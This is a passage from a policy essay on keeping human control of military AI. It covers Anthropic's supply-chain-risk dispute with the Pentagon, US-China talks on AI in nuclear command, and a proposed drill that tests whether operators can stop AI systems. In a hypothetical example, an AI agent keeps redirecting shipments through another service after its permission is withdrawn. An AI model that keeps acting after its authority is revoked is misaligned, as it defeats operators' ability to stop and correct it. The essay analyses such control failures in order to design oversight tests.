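If the military ran its own copy, though, the developer might be unable to obey the order to switch it off. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that during its court case against Anthropic, the government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate ClaudeGov, Anthropic's model for government customers, once the government had deployed it. A company that couldn't manipulate a deployed model couldn't switch off a faulty military copy either.

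The president and the Secretary of War can order the armed forces to disconnect any system they use, including that copy. But the law doesn't require anyone to make sure that this can be done in time, or to tell anyone outside the department that something went wrong. A civilian agency that had shut down a dangerous model everywhere else might not know that it was still running on a classified network. The simplest remedy would be to require Homeland Security and the Pentagon to notify each other whenever either stops a model that the other uses.

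### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Because the law sets so few rules, the supplier's contract can become one of the main limits on how the military uses a model. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether a supplier may set such limits. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he made the designation formal four days later, on 3 March 2026.

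The designation went well beyond cancelling a contract because it also let the government bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how the courts reached opposite results on the same facts.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
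|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Statute | Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the government must show hostile intent | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation invalid, with a permanent injunction against it | Designation upheld |
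| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out | The cause was a contract dispute, not Anthropic's advocacy |

The appeals court did not find that Anthropic had intended harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and a potential military operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms. The Department of War feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court considered that fear reasonable. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under FASCSA too.

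Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on. Until the court acts, the FASCSA designation stands, and contractors have to treat it as binding even though Anthropic won in California.

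The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and a commander needs to know before a battle what the equipment will and won't do. Yet the department could have met that need by buying from another company. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that Hegseth had announced his decision and supplied the reasons afterwards. They also warned that AI companies would stop adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

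The appeals court accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company can't access or change the model after delivery. This bears directly on loss of control because, on that reasoning, a model that declines a dangerous instruction may itself be a security risk. A medical planning tool's refusal to discuss wounds would be a serious fault in wartime, but a careful commander would want a model to refuse to alter the records of its own actions. A statute or a published testing standard could distinguish between these kinds of refusal, which a dispute over procurement law can't do.

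Anthropic's limits also wouldn't have filled most of the gaps in the rules for AI in command networks. They covered surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could have accepted both limits and still used Claude to rank targets or draft options for the president.

### What governments have agreed about nuclear command

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) starts from this statement to discuss the risks that remain. Shanahan calls the consensus encouraging but notes that it is not binding. It also covers only the final decision, as Nazir and Imtiaz point out, and not the AI that shapes what leaders believe in the minutes before.

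The US government has at times favoured broader wording. An early draft of the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy called for governments to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons, Shanahan reports. France, Britain and the United States had used the same wording in a 2022 UN working paper, but that paper doesn't mention AI. Strategic Command's 2025 pledge covers both AI and nuclear use, but applies only to American forces.

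In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. A year later, a second resolution addressed the possible risks of AI in nuclear command and called for human control over such systems. More than 110 states voted in favour, but the United States and Russia, which have by far the largest nuclear arsenals, voted against. General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, so this one depends on persuading the governments that have nuclear weapons.

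Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told the South China Morning Post that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current climate. He still saw broad agreement that AI should be kept strictly out of nuclear command. That agreement can cover only the launch decision, since the United States already uses AI in early warning. Geiss also suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which would require governments to agree on where those thresholds are.

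A separate series of summits, REAIM, deals with responsible military AI more generally. RealClearWire's opinion piece *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) reports that 35 states signed a declaration at the February 2026 summit in Spain, but the United States and China refused. The declaration may still influence the signatories' armies, but it can't reassure the United States and China about each other.

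### Washington and Beijing

The most specific proposals for the two countries come from an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure, BOL News reports. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes similar limits, as well as a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has adopted the proposals.

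A rule against such attacks would address one of the worst cases, in which an AI system disables part of a rival's warning network and the rival has minutes to decide whether this is the start of a nuclear strike. Governments would also find it easier to accept than a limit on their own warning software, because it restricts only what their forces do to other countries.

Agreeing on what human control means will be harder. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua set out to write parallel glossaries, which Brookings publishes as *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that by October 2025 they had still not finished an agreed glossary, and that the American list did not include "meaningful human control". Without a shared definition, both governments could promise human control while one required an officer to check the evidence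 and the other required only a signature.

Some participants therefore suggest starting with something easier. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, supports Sisson's idea of first ranking the risks together. The two sides could agree that an attack on a warning satellite belongs at the top without agreeing on what control means in every other case.

Official contacts resumed in 2026. Xi and Donald Trump agreed in May to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). On 25 September, after another meeting between them, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The channel resembles Jiang's hotline, but if it connects civilian ministries, a call may take too long to reach the officers deciding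 whether to fire. BOL News reports that experts already doubt the existing US-China military line works well in a fast crisis.

Jiang writes that US and Chinese experts in unofficial talks had earlier warned about the mixing of cyber and nuclear risks, but that official policy did not take up their points. Verification is another obstacle. In an interview published in the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Sheena Greitens asked how much promises of human control are worth when it is so hard to verify any use of AI in nuclear command. A hotline is easier to verify because either side can test it with a phone call.

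### Testing whether people can take back control

Most of these rules and promises require governments to keep control of military AI but not to demonstrate that they have it. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes a standard that would require both. The people responsible must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain any consequential action outside the system's authority, within the time the mission allows. Under this standard, if they can't, they have lost control of that operation, whether or not the system was trying to defy them.

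The article gives the example of a military logistics system. An operator finds bad data and withdraws the system's permission to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, so the operator thinks the system has stopped, but an agent handling part of the work continues to change shipments through another service.

To pass the test, a contractor would have to show, using records the AI can't alter, that withdrawing permission stops every process that holds it, including delegated agents and queued jobs. Operators would then have to continue the essential work without the AI. Evaluators would stress the system by giving it unreliable data, cutting off an outside service or withdrawing permission halfway through a task. A system that finished its task only by exceeding its permission would fail, however good the result.

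The time limit covers the whole response, including a final check that the order worked. The slowest result matters more than the average. In a hypothetical example, commanders have ten minutes to stop a system before it does serious harm. They take two minutes in 19 of 20 drills and 40 minutes in the other. The average is 3.9 minutes, well under the limit, but one drill in 20 failed.

By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the Political Declaration, which commits them to being able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Nazir and Imtiaz say the United States has not withdrawn the declaration but seems to pay it little attention. The Senate committee's draft would add ways to terminate an operation and return to manual control. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft does not set a time limit or require a drill in which the staff work without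 the software.

That drill may be the hardest part to pass. The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's products gives a rough idea of how dependent an organisation can become. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and the department's deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities was 30 September, almost seven months later. This was an orderly withdrawal during a lawsuit, and officials could surely disconnect one dangerous system much faster. But the drill also tests whether they can replace what the system did, which seems to take far longer.

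People also lose skills they no longer use, as the Federation of American Scientists warned about nuclear staffs. Officers who learned their work before the software arrived might manage easily without it today, but their successors in five years might not. The drills would therefore have to continue for as long as the system is in use and be repeated after any change of model or permissions.

Commanders will often lack clear evidence of whether a system is under control. The Eurasia Review article says an organisation should reduce a system's permissions and move to a safer way of working if it can't show that the system is still within its limits. That is sensible for supply shipments, but in missile warning an enemy could corrupt the records to make officers switch off their own software just before an attack. The enemy would lose most of the benefit if officers had practised working without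 the software, which is another reason to require the drill.

The test covers only systems that act, which is a large omission because much of the AI in a headquarters only provides information. The chatbot in the Chinese ship case had no authority that anyone could withdraw. By the time officials learned of the mistake, other people had read the report containing it and used the report in their plans.

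A version for decision support would test whether a headquarters can retract false information, because switching off the chatbot would not remove claims already copied into strike plans. Organisers could plant a harmless false claim in an AI-written report, let it circulate for an hour and then announce that it was wrong. They would measure how long the staff took to find every plan and briefing that relied on it and tell everyone who had read them.
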